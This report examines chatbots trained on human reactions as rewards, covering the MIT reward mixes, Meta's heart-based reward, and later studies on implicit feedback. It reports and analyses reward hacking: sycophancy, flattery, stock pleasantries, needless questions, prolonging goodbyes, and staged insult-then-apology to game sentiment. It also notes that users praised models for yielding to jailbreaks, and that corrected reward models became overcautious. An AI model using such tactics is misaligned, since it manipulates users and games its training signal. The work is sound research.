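# Human Reactions as Rewards for Open-Domain Chatbots, and the Behavior They Produce

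## Chatbots, rewards and the reactions people leave in a chat

An open-domain chatbot converses on any subject, with no fixed task to complete. Examples include companion apps and the "socialbots" that university teams built for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Developers can train such a chatbot on the way people react to it: whether they sound pleased, laugh, write at length or keep talking. People produce these reactions just by chatting, so collecting them takes almost no extra effort. But the reactions are only a rough guide to how good a conversation was, and a chatbot that gets better at drawing them out can pick up unwanted habits, like flattering people or asking them pointless questions.

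Developers use people's reactions as rewards because small talk has no test of success that they can write down in advance. A program that books train tickets, for example, has succeeded when the passenger has the right ticket, but a chat about the weekend has no equivalent. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* that any remark has many acceptable replies and no perfect one.

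Developers can train a chatbot to imitate people by having it predict the next turn in a large collection of human conversations. The model learns grammar and some sense of topic this way. But Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, describe how such models tend to reply "I don't know", which is common in the data and fits almost any context but closes the conversation down. When two copies of a bot trained on film subtitles talked to each other, they ended up repeating "See you later".

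### One short chat and its vocabulary

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his bread has failed again. The bot replies that he has at least invented a new kind of doorstop, and he types "hahaha". The bot asks who taught him to bake, and he writes eight lines about his grandmother's kitchen. When the bot replies that grandmothers are wonderful and asks for his favorite color, he closes the app.

A bot's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next word or reply. In a modern chatbot, the policy is a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next word given the text so far. A reward is a number that scores what the bot did, and the goal of training is to make that number as large as possible. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy by trial and error, making replies more probable when high rewards follow them and less probable when low rewards do.

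Let a laugh be worth 1 point, a long message 1 point and a departure 0. The joke arguably deserves some credit for the grandmother story too, since it put the man in a mood to talk. Algorithms handle this by crediting each reply with later rewards as well, shrunk by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, the doorstop joke gets 1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 0 = 1.9. The question about his teacher gets 1, and the remark about colors gets 0.

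Developers train a reward model to score replies that nobody has seen yet. This second model predicts how people will judge a reply or react to it. In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot*, Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2017) built an early reward model for the Alexa Prize, Amazon's contest for conversational bots. It predicted the score from 1 to 5 that a user would give at the end of a chat, using 23 features such as the length and tone of the user's last message. Its predictions were poor, and their rank correlation with the real scores was 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. The team had only 4,340 scored chats for training and testing.

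In online training, the bot tries new replies on real or simulated people, and its policy changes as the reactions come in. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log of past chats instead. Jaques and colleagues chose the offline method so that they could test a bot before strangers talked to it. They had in mind a Microsoft chatbot that was praising Hitler within 24 hours of its release in 2016. But the log only records how people reacted to replies the bot actually gave. The algorithm has to estimate what reward any other reply would have earned, and its estimates can be far too high.

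The points in this example are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about, which is whether the man had a good conversation. His departure is the hardest to interpret, because he may have been bored by the question about colors or his next loaf may have been ready. A designer who rewards the number of turns has to count it as a failure either way.

Reward hacking means raising a reward in ways that do not serve its purpose. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from Meta. The researchers trained a chatbot partly on a reward model that predicted "Love" reactions, the hearts that users of the Meta AI assistant can attach to a message. Too much optimization for hearts could make the bot repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often left hearts when ending a chat warmly, so the reward model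 had probably learned to score warm goodbyes highly, whether or not the user was leaving.

### Why not just ask people?

The heart is explicit feedback, a judgment the user gives on purpose, like a thumbs-up, a vote or a rating. Han and colleagues call it implicit, but a user has to press and hold a message to leave a heart. An implicit reaction is something a user does in the ordinary course of a chat, such as laughing or replying at length, that developers read as a judgment of the bot.

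Explicit feedback shows more clearly what the user thinks, but it is rare. About 0.1 percent of Meta AI's messages received a heart. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 1 to 3 percent of users ever give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and earlier work suggesting that asking people for feedback often makes them less satisfied. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) told paid testers to use the voting buttons, but the testers still voted too rarely to provide a good training signal.

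The people who do answer are also an unrepresentative sample. Alexa users could skip the final rating by stopping the app, and Serban and colleagues discarded unrated chats. They acknowledged that this probably biased their reward model, since the users who left no rating may well have been those who found the bot very poor.

Both gaps are smaller for implicit reactions. Every message has a length and a tone, which the user supplies without extra effort. The 2019 log from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) held 14,232 pairs of user message and bot reply, and the researchers could decide afterward which reactions to count and how to turn them into rewards. Signals can also come from outside the text. Chang and colleagues recorded mouse movements and, through webcams, eye movements while paid workers compared pairs of chatbot answers. Adding these recordings raised the accuracy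 of predicting which answer a worker preferred from about 55 to 64 percent, which is still weak given that guessing would give about 50.

Researchers disagree about how useful such signals are for training, even the most informative kind, in which the user's next message is a complaint or a correction. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, mined two public chat logs for these messages. Using the content of the complaints improved a model on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute the disappointing results to how researchers score them. They had models revise faulty replies with and without access to the user's complaint. On 1,000 real cases, the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70 to 89 percent for a larger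 model and from 26 to 53 percent for a smaller one. But in cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the problem, an AI judge picked that revision just 34 percent of the time for the larger model and 54 percent for the smaller.

I would put limited weight on the exact figures for real chats, because another AI model labeled problems as fixed or not, and its labels on those chats agreed only weakly with a human check (a kappa of 0.24, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance).

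The study also left out praise. Developers can learn from a complaint what the bot did wrong, but "hahaha" shows only that something went right, so the result applies to laughter and message length only weakly, if at all.

### Rewards before real reactions

The first attempts to train open-domain bots by reinforcement learning used no human reactions. Li and colleagues wrote three rewards by hand. One favored replies that were unlikely to draw a dull answer from a list of eight, one penalized a bot for repeating its own previous turn, and one, with half the total weight, favored replies that fit the preceding conversation. Two copies of the bot then practiced by chatting with each other. Their chats lasted an average of 4.48 turns before becoming dull or repetitive, compared with 2.68 for a bot trained only by imitation. This measure is similar to the reward, since it also relied on a list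 of eight dull phrases. Human judgments are better evidence. Judges preferred whole conversations from the new bot to those from a stronger baseline 72 percent of the time and the reverse 12 percent, though single replies were hardly better. The team concluded that no handwritten formula could cover everything that makes a conversation good, and that ideally the rewards would come from people.

*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2018) describes an Alexa Prize bot with 22 separate reply generators, in which reinforcement learning trained only the selector that chose among their suggestions. One version of the selector learned from users' final scores, spread evenly over the turns of a chat. It also made early use of an implicit reaction, since a reply got a reward of zero if the user's next message was negative in tone. Another version was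 trained in simulated conversations, with rewards based on crowd workers' ratings of single replies. The team compared versions in A/B tests, which randomly assign each user one version. In the first round, the simulation-trained selector got the best ratings (3.15 out of 5, against 2.86), while the score-trained one had the longest chats (18.8 turns, against 15.1). This is weak evidence that long chats and good chats differ, because the margins of error on length overlap and, in two later rounds, the selector with the higher average rating also had the longer chats.

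Shin, Xu and colleagues (2019) came closer to rewarding the reaction itself in *HappyBot*. They trained a model to predict how positive or negative the user's next message would be, and used the prediction as the reward. For comparison, they rewarded another bot for making its own replies sound positive. When a speaker described freezing at the front of a roller coaster queue, the bot rewarded for sounding positive replied that it sounded like a lot of fun. The bot rewarded for the predicted reaction replied, "I bet you were scared." Raters scored 50 sample dialogues and gave this bot 3.33 out of 5 for empathy, compared with 3.18 for the bot rewarded for sounding positive and 3.01 for a bot trained only by imitation. However, no live user reacted to the bot during training, and the predictor was right only about 71 percent of the time. The MIT experiments that began in 2019 replaced the prediction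 with real people's logged reactions.

### Four kinds of degenerate behavior

In this report, a behavior is degenerate when it raises the reward but makes the conversation worse. Four kinds recur in the evidence, and they overlap.

The crudest failure is nonsense that earns a high reward. One of the bots that Jaques and colleagues trained in 2019 had no incentive to stay close to normal English and was rewarded partly for asking questions. It asked a question in every turn and filled each reply to the maximum length with phrases like "where did you say to me?" This failure is the easiest to catch, because anyone who chats with such a bot for a minute can tell that it is broken.

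Ingratiation means winning favor with cheerfulness, praise or reassurance, regardless of what the content calls for. When the MIT team added a penalty for straying from normal language, the bot's sentences became plausible and its tone became overly sweet. Its reply to "hey, what's up?" included "i'm so happy that you're not alone". In the bread chat, an ingratiating bot would tell the man that his loaf sounds delicious. If it also assured him that his flawed method was sound, that would be sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

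Repetition of stock pleasantries is hard to notice when reading one reply at a time. Serban and colleagues found that crowd workers overrated generic replies, which become tiresome when repeated, and lowered those ratings by hand. In the 2020 experiments, Jaques and colleagues found that bots trained on reactions repeated themselves more than the language model they started from. They suspected that the small log was the cause, because the bots had narrowed their output to the few kinds of conversation that had earned high rewards in it. Meta's "Bye! Sending Love!" is an example of both repetition and ingratiation.

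Engagement-seeking covers needless questions, provocation and delaying a goodbye. Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in turns, time, active days or return visits, and companies have commercial reasons to want more of it. The designers of Microsoft's companion bot XiaoIce used the number of turns per session to guide their work. Questions are harder to classify as engagement-seeking because good listeners ask them too. The bot that Li and colleagues trained tended to end its turns with a question, and judges found its replies easier to answer than the baseline's by 52 percent to 23. Asking the man about who taught him to bake drew out a story he evidently wanted to tell, while asking for his favorite color gave him nothing. If he answered both questions, a reward that counts turns would be the same for each.

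## How sentiment, laughter and conversation length become rewards

In 2019, Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots at MIT with a combination of seven rewards, one of which was the number of turns in a conversation. In their 2020 study, they dropped that reward and two others, kept the remaining four with small changes, and added four new ones. Each reward is a rule for turning text into a number, and most of the rules are simple enough to apply by hand.

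Many of these rewards began as ways to grade finished bots. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) measured features such as laughter and message length in people's chats with bots, and fitted a formula that predicted people's ratings from them. They then applied the formula to a bot's chats with itself to estimate its quality without recruiting testers. They suggested precautions for developers who want to train a bot to raise its own score, such as having the bot talk to a different bot or to a frozen copy of itself.

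### The user's mood

The MIT team rewarded positive sentiment because psychologists have found that emotion helps people in a conversation feel understood. To measure it, they used DeepMoji, a model that Felbo, Mislove and colleagues (2017) describe in *Using millions of emoji occurrences to learn any-domain representations for detecting sentiment*. DeepMoji learned to read emotion by predicting which emoji people had put in their tweets. Given a message u, it assigns a probability p_k to each of 64 common emoji. The MIT researchers gave every emoji a weight w_k, higher for happier ones, and added up the results:

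$$r_{\text{sentiment}}(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{64} w_k \, p_k(u)$$

In an invented example, DeepMoji gives the message "hahaha i forgot the yeast" a probability of 0.5 for the face with tears of joy and 0.3 for a weary face. If the weights of these emoji are 1 and −0.5, and all other emoji have a weight of 0, the message scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.35. The researchers set the real weights by judgment, after watching how well DeepMoji detected users' emotions in online chat.

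The 2019 mix included a separate reward for sentiment transition. The team reasoned that a user's mood should improve over a conversation, so a chat earned the reward if the user's most positive moment came after the most negative one. Because only the order matters, a chat earns it when the user goes from furious to slightly less furious, but not when the user starts out thrilled and ends up merely content. Ghandeharioun and colleagues had used the same name for the change in the user's sentiment from just before a bot's reply to just after it, which at least ties the change to a particular reply.

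The team measured laughter by counting how many times the string "ha" occurred in the user's message, so "hahaha" earns the bot 3 points. In 2020 they also counted other typed laughs, such as "lol". They chose laughter because it builds solidarity between people, but the count depends on typing habits as well as amusement. For example, "that's the funniest thing I've read all week" should earn no points. Taken literally, the rule would count the "ha" in "that's", but the team reported that laughter was extremely rare in their tests, which suggests that their code ignored such words.

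### Longer messages and longer chats

Two more of the 2019 rewards used talkativeness as a sign of engagement. Words elicited is the number of words in the user's next message. The 2020 mix did not include it, but other researchers kept using the signal. For example, *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (Pang, Roller and colleagues, 2023) used the length of users' replies to improve Meta's BlenderBot chatbot.

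The reward for conversation length is harder to define, because a chat has only one length and the algorithm needs a score for every reply in it. The MIT team followed the designers of XiaoIce in treating the number of turns as an indicator of quality, and then spread that number over the chat. If the whole chat has N utterances, utterance number n receives

$$r_n = \gamma^{N-n} N \quad \text{for } n < N$$

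where γ is again a discount factor. The credit shrinks with distance from the end of the chat.

### What the bot itself writes

The other rewards score the bot's text, either alone or compared with the user's. In 2019 there were two, one for similarity and one for questions.

The researchers measured similarity using sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a sentence's meaning. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and a reply received a higher reward the closer its list was to that of the user's message. They cited evidence that people who match each other's style of language are more likely to form lasting relationships, but their practical aim was to keep their bots on topic, since the bots tended to lose the topic within a few utterances. In 2020 the team switched to a newer embedding model and added a reward for using the same words as the user.

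A reply gets 0.5 for containing a question word (how, what, where, why, when or who) and another 0.5 for containing a question mark. The team rewarded questions because they considered asking them an important part of active listening. The rule is only a rough test for a question, since the question "do you bake often?" and the exclamation "what a lovely loaf!" both get 0.5.

The 2020 mix also rewarded the bot for its own positive sentiment, measured with the same emoji score, and for avoiding repetition. Two rewards counted repeated words, one within a single reply and the other across the whole chat. Both ignored stop words, very common words such as "the". The researchers negated both counts so that less repetition meant a higher reward.

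### Scoring one reply by hand

Suppose the man with the failed bread types "my loaf came out flat again". The bot replies, "you've invented a new doorstop! what went wrong?" He answers "hahaha i forgot the yeast" and leaves. The table shows the score for the bot's reply under both mixes, assuming sentiment scores of 0.35 for the user's message (as above) and 0.2 for the bot's reply, a similarity in meaning of 0.4, and a value of 1 for a successful sentiment transition. The reply is utterance 2 of 3, so with γ = 0.5 it gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 for conversation length.

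| Reward | Score | 2019 weight | 2019 points | 2020 weight | 2020 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User sentiment | 0.35 | 0.142 | 0.050 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| Sentiment transition | 1 | 0.142 | 0.142 | – | – |
| User laughter | 3 | 0.153 | 0.459 | 0.10 | 0.300 |
| Words elicited | 5 | 0.148 | 0.738 | – | – |
| Conversation length | 1.5 | 0.120 | 0.180 | – | – |
| Similarity in meaning | 0.4 | 0.138 | 0.055 | 0.15 | 0.060 |
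| Shared words | 0 | – | – | 0.15 | 0 |
| Question | 1 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| Bot sentiment | 0.2 | – | – | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| Repetition within the reply | 0 | – | – | 0.15 | 0 |
| Repetition across the chat | 0 | – | – | 0.15 | 0 |
| Total | | 1.00 | 1.78 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

In the 2019 column, words elicited has 15 percent of the weight but contributes 41 percent of the points, because a word count has no upper limit, while the question score never exceeds 1. If the man had written 80 words about his grandmother, words elicited alone would have added almost 12 points, and the bot's question would hardly have affected the total. In the 2020 column, laughter supplies more than half the points for the same reason.

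In a related project, *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019) dealt with this problem by standardizing each reward before weighting it. They subtracted its average and divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely its values vary. A 5 percent weight then means roughly the same thing for every reward. The published descriptions of the 2019 and 2020 mixes don't mention this step for training, so their weights are a poor guide to how strongly each reward influenced the bots.

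The weights have little basis in data. Each weight in the 2019 paper is a two-digit number, from 0.65 for conversation length to 0.85 for questions, divided by 5.42, the sum of all seven numbers. The team apparently started with these rough values and rescaled them to add up to 1. The paper prints most of the results to eight decimal places, which makes them look carefully calculated, but it does not explain where the original values came from. In 2020 the researchers tried three sets of weights, including a uniform one, and chose among them by chatting with the bots.

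In 2020, they chose rewards more systematically. They calculated 30 candidates and kept those that tended to be higher for replies that users had upvoted. Conversation length did not pass this test.

### Which replies get the credit for a long chat?

The formula for conversation length gives later utterances much more reward than earlier ones. The 2019 paper does not give a value of γ for this reward, so this example assumes 0.5, the discount factor the team used in training. In a chat of ten utterances, utterance 9 gets 0.5 × 10 = 5, utterance 5 gets 0.5⁵ × 10, or about 0.31, and utterance 1 gets 0.5⁹ × 10, or about 0.02.

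If the bot opened the chat and the user had the last word, the bot's replies are the odd-numbered utterances, and its last reply gets 75 percent of the bot's total credit. The user wrote one more message after that reply and then left. The opening line, which may have drawn the user in, gets almost nothing.

With γ = 0.5, an opening line gets a smaller reward when the chat goes on for longer. In a chat of four utterances it gets 0.5³ × 4 = 0.5, about 25 times what it gets in a chat of ten. Training passes some of the later rewards back to earlier replies but shrinks them at each step. If each utterance counts as one step, the opening line's total is still only about 0.18 in the ten-utterance chat, against 1.5 in the chat of four.

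The reward still favors long chats in one sense. The second-to-last utterance gets 10 in a chat of twenty utterances and 5 in a chat of ten, so the bot gets the most reward for saying the kind of thing that comes near the end of long conversations, which is often a goodbye. Meta's reward model for hearts may have come to favor warm closing lines in a similar way.

A higher γ would spread the credit more evenly. At 0.9, utterances 9, 5 and 1 would get credit of 9, 5.9 and 3.9, respectively. But early replies that had nothing to do with why the user stayed would also get substantial credit. Saleh and colleagues point to a related difficulty with bots that learn one word at a time. The algorithm has to work out which words deserve credit for a reward that depends on several turns of conversation.

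### The cheapest way to earn each reward

In 2019, Jaques and colleagues described the question reward as easy for the bot to exploit by itself, and grouped the other six as rewards that depend on a positive response from a person. But similarity does not belong in that group, because the bot can score well by writing something similar to the message the user has already sent, without any further reaction from the user.

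Rewards the bot can earn alone made up 30 percent of the weight in 2019 and 80 percent in 2020, if similarity is counted among them. In 2020, only user sentiment and laughter, at 10 percent each, still required the user to react. The shift makes sense because a bot has much more control over its own wording than over a stranger's mood, and developers can score any reply as soon as it is written. But the rewards a bot can earn alone reflect the researchers' idea of a good reply, much as the handwritten rewards of Li and colleagues did in 2016. People's reactions influenced them only indirectly, through the votes that helped to select them.

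The rewards that a bot can earn alone have very cheap solutions:

- For questions, the single word "what?" earns the full point.
- For similarity and shared words, the bot can repeat the user's message back.
- For its own sentiment, it can announce in every reply that it is happy.
- For low repetition, it can say very little, or use only stop words.

The last of these weakens the protection the repetition rewards are supposed to provide. Common lists of stop words include "what", "about" and "you", so a bot could end every reply with "what about you?" without penalty.

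Saleh and colleagues rewarded a bot only for asking questions and trained it word by word, and it quickly learned this kind of solution, asking the same question over and over. In a comparison of ten bots, testers gave it the lowest total rating, 9.8 out of 28, yet had their longest chats with it. A second bot with the same reward, whose training also adjusted a representation of each reply as a whole, asked more varied questions and got the highest rating, 14.1. A crude reward therefore does not always produce a bad bot, because the training method also matters.

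Saleh et al. and Ghandeharioun et al. both argue that combining rewards makes them harder to exploit, since the goals sometimes conflict. This should discourage the crudest tricks. A bot that says only "what?" will score badly on similarity, and one that parrots the user will ask few questions. But the 2020 rewards don't always conflict. If a user mentions baking, the reply "i love baking! what about you?" is cheerful, asks a question, stays on topic, shares a word with the user's message and contains no repeated words. The bot could use the same template for gardening or football, and the only word it would repeat across the chat is "love".

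Rewards that a person must supply are harder to exploit because the bot needs the person's cooperation, but politeness makes some of that cooperation easy to get. The easiest way to get positive sentiment is to offer a pleasantry that calls for thanks. In one sample chat from 2020, a bot wished the user a great day and all the best, and the user replied, "oh thank you that's very sweet of you." The reply was positive, but it shows little about whether the bot was worth talking to.

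A bot can earn the laughter reward with nonsense, because people laugh at a broken bot as well as at a good joke, and "haha what?" counts as laughter in both cases. It can get users to write more by misunderstanding them, so that they have to explain themselves again. It can earn the reward for sentiment transition by insulting the user early on and apologizing later, so that the conversation's best moment comes after its worst.

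The simplest way for a chatbot to prolong a conversation is to answer a goodbye with another question. Many people will feel rude leaving without replying, and every extra turn increases a reward based on conversation length.

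## Whether the reactions track the quality of a reply

Before training a bot on a reaction, developers can check whether good replies draw more of it than bad ones. Jaques and colleagues used such a test to choose the rewards in their 2020 work. They sorted the replies in their log into upvoted, downvoted and neutral groups, then compared the groups' average scores on the 30 candidate rewards. They expressed the scores in standard deviations from the mean to put word counts and sentiment on the same scale.

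Among the rewards based on the user's next message, the team named only sentiment and laughter as associated with votes. Upvoted replies also tended to be more cheerful, less repetitive and closer to the user's message in meaning and wording. Neither conversation length nor specificity, measured by word rarity, was associated with votes. The team's detailed list of features associated with votes also omits questions, though the team rewarded them.

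The result for conversation length is less damaging than it looks, because it can't settle whether longer chats are better as a whole. A vote is about one reply, and replies in the same chat differ in this reward only by their distance from the end. If a long chat contains one upvote and one downvote, its length counts toward both the upvoted and the downvoted replies. Length is also a difficult signal to use because Meta's researchers working on BlenderBot found it hard to predict from the conversation so far. Replies don't seem to get better as a chat goes on, either. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025), users of a coaching chatbot gave an average rating of 4.36 out of 5 in the first five turns and 4.12 from the fifteenth turn on.

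The results may overstate how well sentiment and laughter track the quality of a reply. The same person supplies the vote and the next message, so someone in a good mood may upvote more and laugh more whatever the bot wrote. Votes were also scarce, and with 30 candidates, a few could correlate with the votes by chance.

### Changing the bot's habits

Researchers can get around the problem of mood by changing the bot and checking whether people's ratings change too. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) compared 28 versions of a chatbot that differed in how much they repeated themselves, how rare their words were, how closely they stuck to the user's last message and how often they asked questions. More than 100 crowd workers tried each version, chatting for six turns and then rating qualities such as engagingness, fluency and listening.

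The team controlled how often the bot asked questions by labeling its training examples with a number from 0 to 10 for question frequency. The model learned to associate the numbers with those frequencies, so the researchers could set one number for a whole conversation. To control repetition and how closely replies related to the user's message, they raised or lowered the probability of certain words as the bot wrote. They tried both methods to control the use of rare words.

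Cutting repetition improved every quality that the crowd workers rated. Rarer words made the bot more engaging up to a point, but somewhat less fluent. Asking questions also helped. The most engaging version asked one in 65.7 percent of its turns, compared with 50 percent for the version that only controlled repetition and 28.8 percent for people in the training data. The version rated the best listener asked one in 48.9 percent of turns. Only 11.9 percent of the crowd workers said that a bot asking a question in practically every turn asked too many. But their task was to get to know their partner, and the researchers warn that people may be less patient with questions in ordinary conversation.

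Two of these findings conflict with the MIT votes. Rare words helped in the experiment but were not associated with upvotes, even though the MIT team borrowed its measure of them from See and colleagues. Similarity to the user's message was associated with upvotes, but none of the four settings that changed it in the experiment did better than leaving it alone. The bots were different, which may explain part of this. Another possible reason is that on-topic replies are usually coherent too, so similarity can accompany upvotes without causing them. When See's team raised similarity directly, the rating for making sense fell from 3.70 to 3.41 out of 4. The researchers had read 100 examples beforehand and thought this version was less likely to ignore the user, but the crowd workers rated it a slightly worse listener.

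### Reactions in the logs of working assistants

More recent studies use logs from far more capable assistants, which people mostly use for tasks. The studies' findings only partly apply to open-domain chat, because a dull remark, unlike a wrong answer, gives users nothing definite to complain about.

Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *UXBench*, searched 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant for signs of dissatisfaction. They found 10,337 messages that repeated an earlier request and 4,773 that rephrased one, but only 199 complaints and 65 clicks on the dislike button. Each repeated or rephrased request adds a turn to the chat, so a reward for conversation length would have credited the assistant for 15,110 apparent failures. Other failures cut the chat short; in a sample of 2,000 complaints, more than 83 percent of the chats ended right after the assistant's poor attempt to fix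 the problem.

*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) had three annotators read transcripts of chats with an assistant for hands-on tasks and guess how the user had rated each chat. Their guesses agreed well with one another (a correlation of 0.70) but poorly with the users' real ratings (0.24). None of the 39 features measured across 5,000 rated chats correlated strongly with the ratings.

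Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, asked a similar question using chats in which users had reported whether they were dissatisfied. Users were dissatisfied in 17.8 percent of cases, which is also the average precision a model would get by guessing. Models that read the users' messages beat this by up to 15 percentage points, so the messages contain clues, but most of the dissatisfaction is still hard to detect from them. Comparing each message with the same user's previous one seemed to help, which makes sense because "ok" is more informative from someone who has been writing paragraphs than from someone who always writes that way.

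### When praise is a bad sign

Liu and colleagues studied what people were reacting to by hand-labeling every user turn in just over 100 conversations. The conversations came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a log from a website where visitors test and compare models, and WildChat, a log from a service that gave people free access to GPT models in return for their conversations. They found that praise was rare, while complaints and rephrased requests were common in later turns.

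The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini find feedback in a much larger sample. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic on average than random prompts. In LMSYS, they were also of lower quality, scoring 0.18 on a scale that covers features such as specificity and real-world use, compared with 0.23 for prompts that led to complaints and 0.31 for random ones. The researchers read these prompts and found that many were attempts to "jailbreak" the model, or talk it out of its safety rules, and that users praised it for giving in. A bot trained to earn such praise would learn to give in more often.

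In WildChat, however, the prompts behind praise were slightly better than average, so the meaning of praise seems to depend on who uses the service and why. The exact comparisons are also unreliable. When the researchers checked GPT-4o-mini's labels against their own, only about a quarter of the messages it had marked as praise were praise.

Complaints can also mislead, because some reflect one person's taste. For example, a user might ask for a pasta recipe and only afterward mention that it has to be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used an AI model to screen real complaints and corrections, and it classified just 47.9 percent as containing a lesson that would apply to everyone asking the same question.

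Liu and colleagues also tested whether the feedback was useful for training. In the simplest version, they made praised replies more likely and replies that drew complaints less likely. This did little to improve the model Vicuna on short questions and made it worse on longer, harder ones. Its score on the hard questions fell from 26.0 to 21.3 with the LMSYS feedback and to 24.3 with the WildChat feedback. A second model, Mistral, started much lower and improved on the hard questions from −19.0 to 11.7 with the WildChat feedback, but it hardly changed with the LMSYS feedback.

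They got their gains on short questions by using what the complaints said. A stronger model used each complaint to rewrite the faulty reply, and the smaller models learned from the rewrites. As a control, other copies of the smaller models learned from the stronger model's fresh answers to randomly chosen prompts. The models trained on rewrites scored higher than the controls in three of the four comparisons on short questions but lower in all four on hard ones, in one case by 31.8 to 56.2. Much of the smaller models' gains therefore came from copying a better model, which doesn't require user reactions.

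### Filtering the reactions first

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had more success with WildChat by cleaning up the reactions before training a reward model on them. In an initial sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, an AI classifier labeled 82 percent neutral, 17 percent negative and 1 percent positive. Because open praise was so rare, they counted some follow-up questions as positive, on the theory that people ask them when a reply has interested them.

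Their instructions to the classifier were stricter than this theory suggests. To count as positive, a follow-up question had to show clear positive feeling, as in "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" But when the user's attitude was unclear, the classifier could label the case positive if it rated the reply itself as good. Some labels may therefore reflect an AI model's assessment of the reply instead of the user's reaction to it. The researchers relabeled another 12,310 unclear cases as positive because the user's message closely resembled a nearby, positively labeled one. They checked this assumption on only 20 examples, and it held for 90 percent of them.

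The other major correction concerned refusals. Users often object when a model rightly declines a dangerous request, and a reward model trained on those objections learns to penalize refusals. The researchers found and corrected 572 such cases, about 0.3 percent of the 186,000 in their final dataset. The smaller of their two reward models preferred a refusal to a harmful answer in 90.4 percent of tests with the correction and 28.5 percent without it. But the correction also made the model favor refusals too often. With harmless requests, it preferred the helpful answer in 72 percent of tests, down from 97 percent.

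Their larger reward model did well on tests that penalize a preference for style over substance. It chose the better answer in 69.7 percent of the hardest cases, compared with 62.8 percent for the best of eight conventional reward models. It was weaker on a broader benchmark, where it scored 86.0 percent and the best score was 95.1. Peng and colleagues then used it to train a chat model, whose average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 after training with a conventional reward model.

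This is good evidence that logged reactions contain usable information about quality, at least after heavy filtering. But most of the clear reactions were complaints and corrections about tasks, and the benchmarks covered subjects like mathematics, following instructions and writing. The results therefore don't show whether a laugh or a long message would work as well.

### Silence is not dislike

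Peng's team discarded the cases that stayed unclear. A developer who rewards laughter can't easily do that, because a message without a laugh still gets a score of zero. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with such scores. First, users often like a reply without showing it, so the lack of a reaction doesn't mean they disliked it. Second, some replies invite a reaction more than others. For instance, people might copy a useful factual answer into their notes, but they rarely copy small talk, even when they enjoy it.

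The researchers describe a reaction as the product of two hidden facts:

$$Y = Y^* \times T$$

Here Y* is 1 if the user likes the reply, T is 1 if the user is inclined to react, and each is 0 otherwise. These two variables divide replies into four groups, and a visible reaction (Y = 1) appears only in the group where both are 1.

Suppose a bot makes 1,000 jokes and 1,000 sympathetic remarks, and the reaction of interest is laughter. Users like 50 percent of the jokes and 70 percent of the sympathetic remarks. They are inclined to laugh after 40 percent of the jokes but only 5 percent of the sympathetic remarks.

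| Group | Reaction in the log | Jokes | Sympathetic remarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liked, user inclined to react | Laugh | 200 | 35 |
| Disliked, user inclined to react | None | 200 | 15 |
| Liked, user not inclined to react | None | 300 | 665 |
| Disliked, user not inclined to react | None | 300 | 285 |

A reward model trained to count silence as dislike will predict a 20 percent success rate for jokes and 3.5 percent for sympathetic remarks, although users like the sympathetic remarks more. A bot trained on these scores would joke with people who wanted comfort.

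To correct for this, Wang and colleagues train one small network to estimate p, the probability that the user likes a reply, and another to estimate q, the probability that the user is inclined to react. If there is no reaction, the probability that the user liked the reply anyway is

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{no reaction}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{1-pq}$$

For a sympathetic remark this is 0.7 × 0.95 / 0.965, or about 0.69, and for a joke it is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.375. Training then counts each silent sympathetic remark as 69 percent liked instead of as a failure. Adding the 35 laughs to 69 percent of the 965 silent cases gives the correct total of 700 liked remarks. The networks start with poor estimates, so the method alternates between estimating the groups and updating the networks.

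A log records only how often people react to a remark, which is the share of users who like it multiplied by the share of those users who react. A rate of 3.5 percent could mean that 70 percent of users like the remark and 5 percent of those react, or that 5 percent like it and 70 percent of those react. The two networks have symmetric training formulas, so the formulas don't determine which network estimates liking and which estimates the inclination to react. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities of the four groups are already correct.

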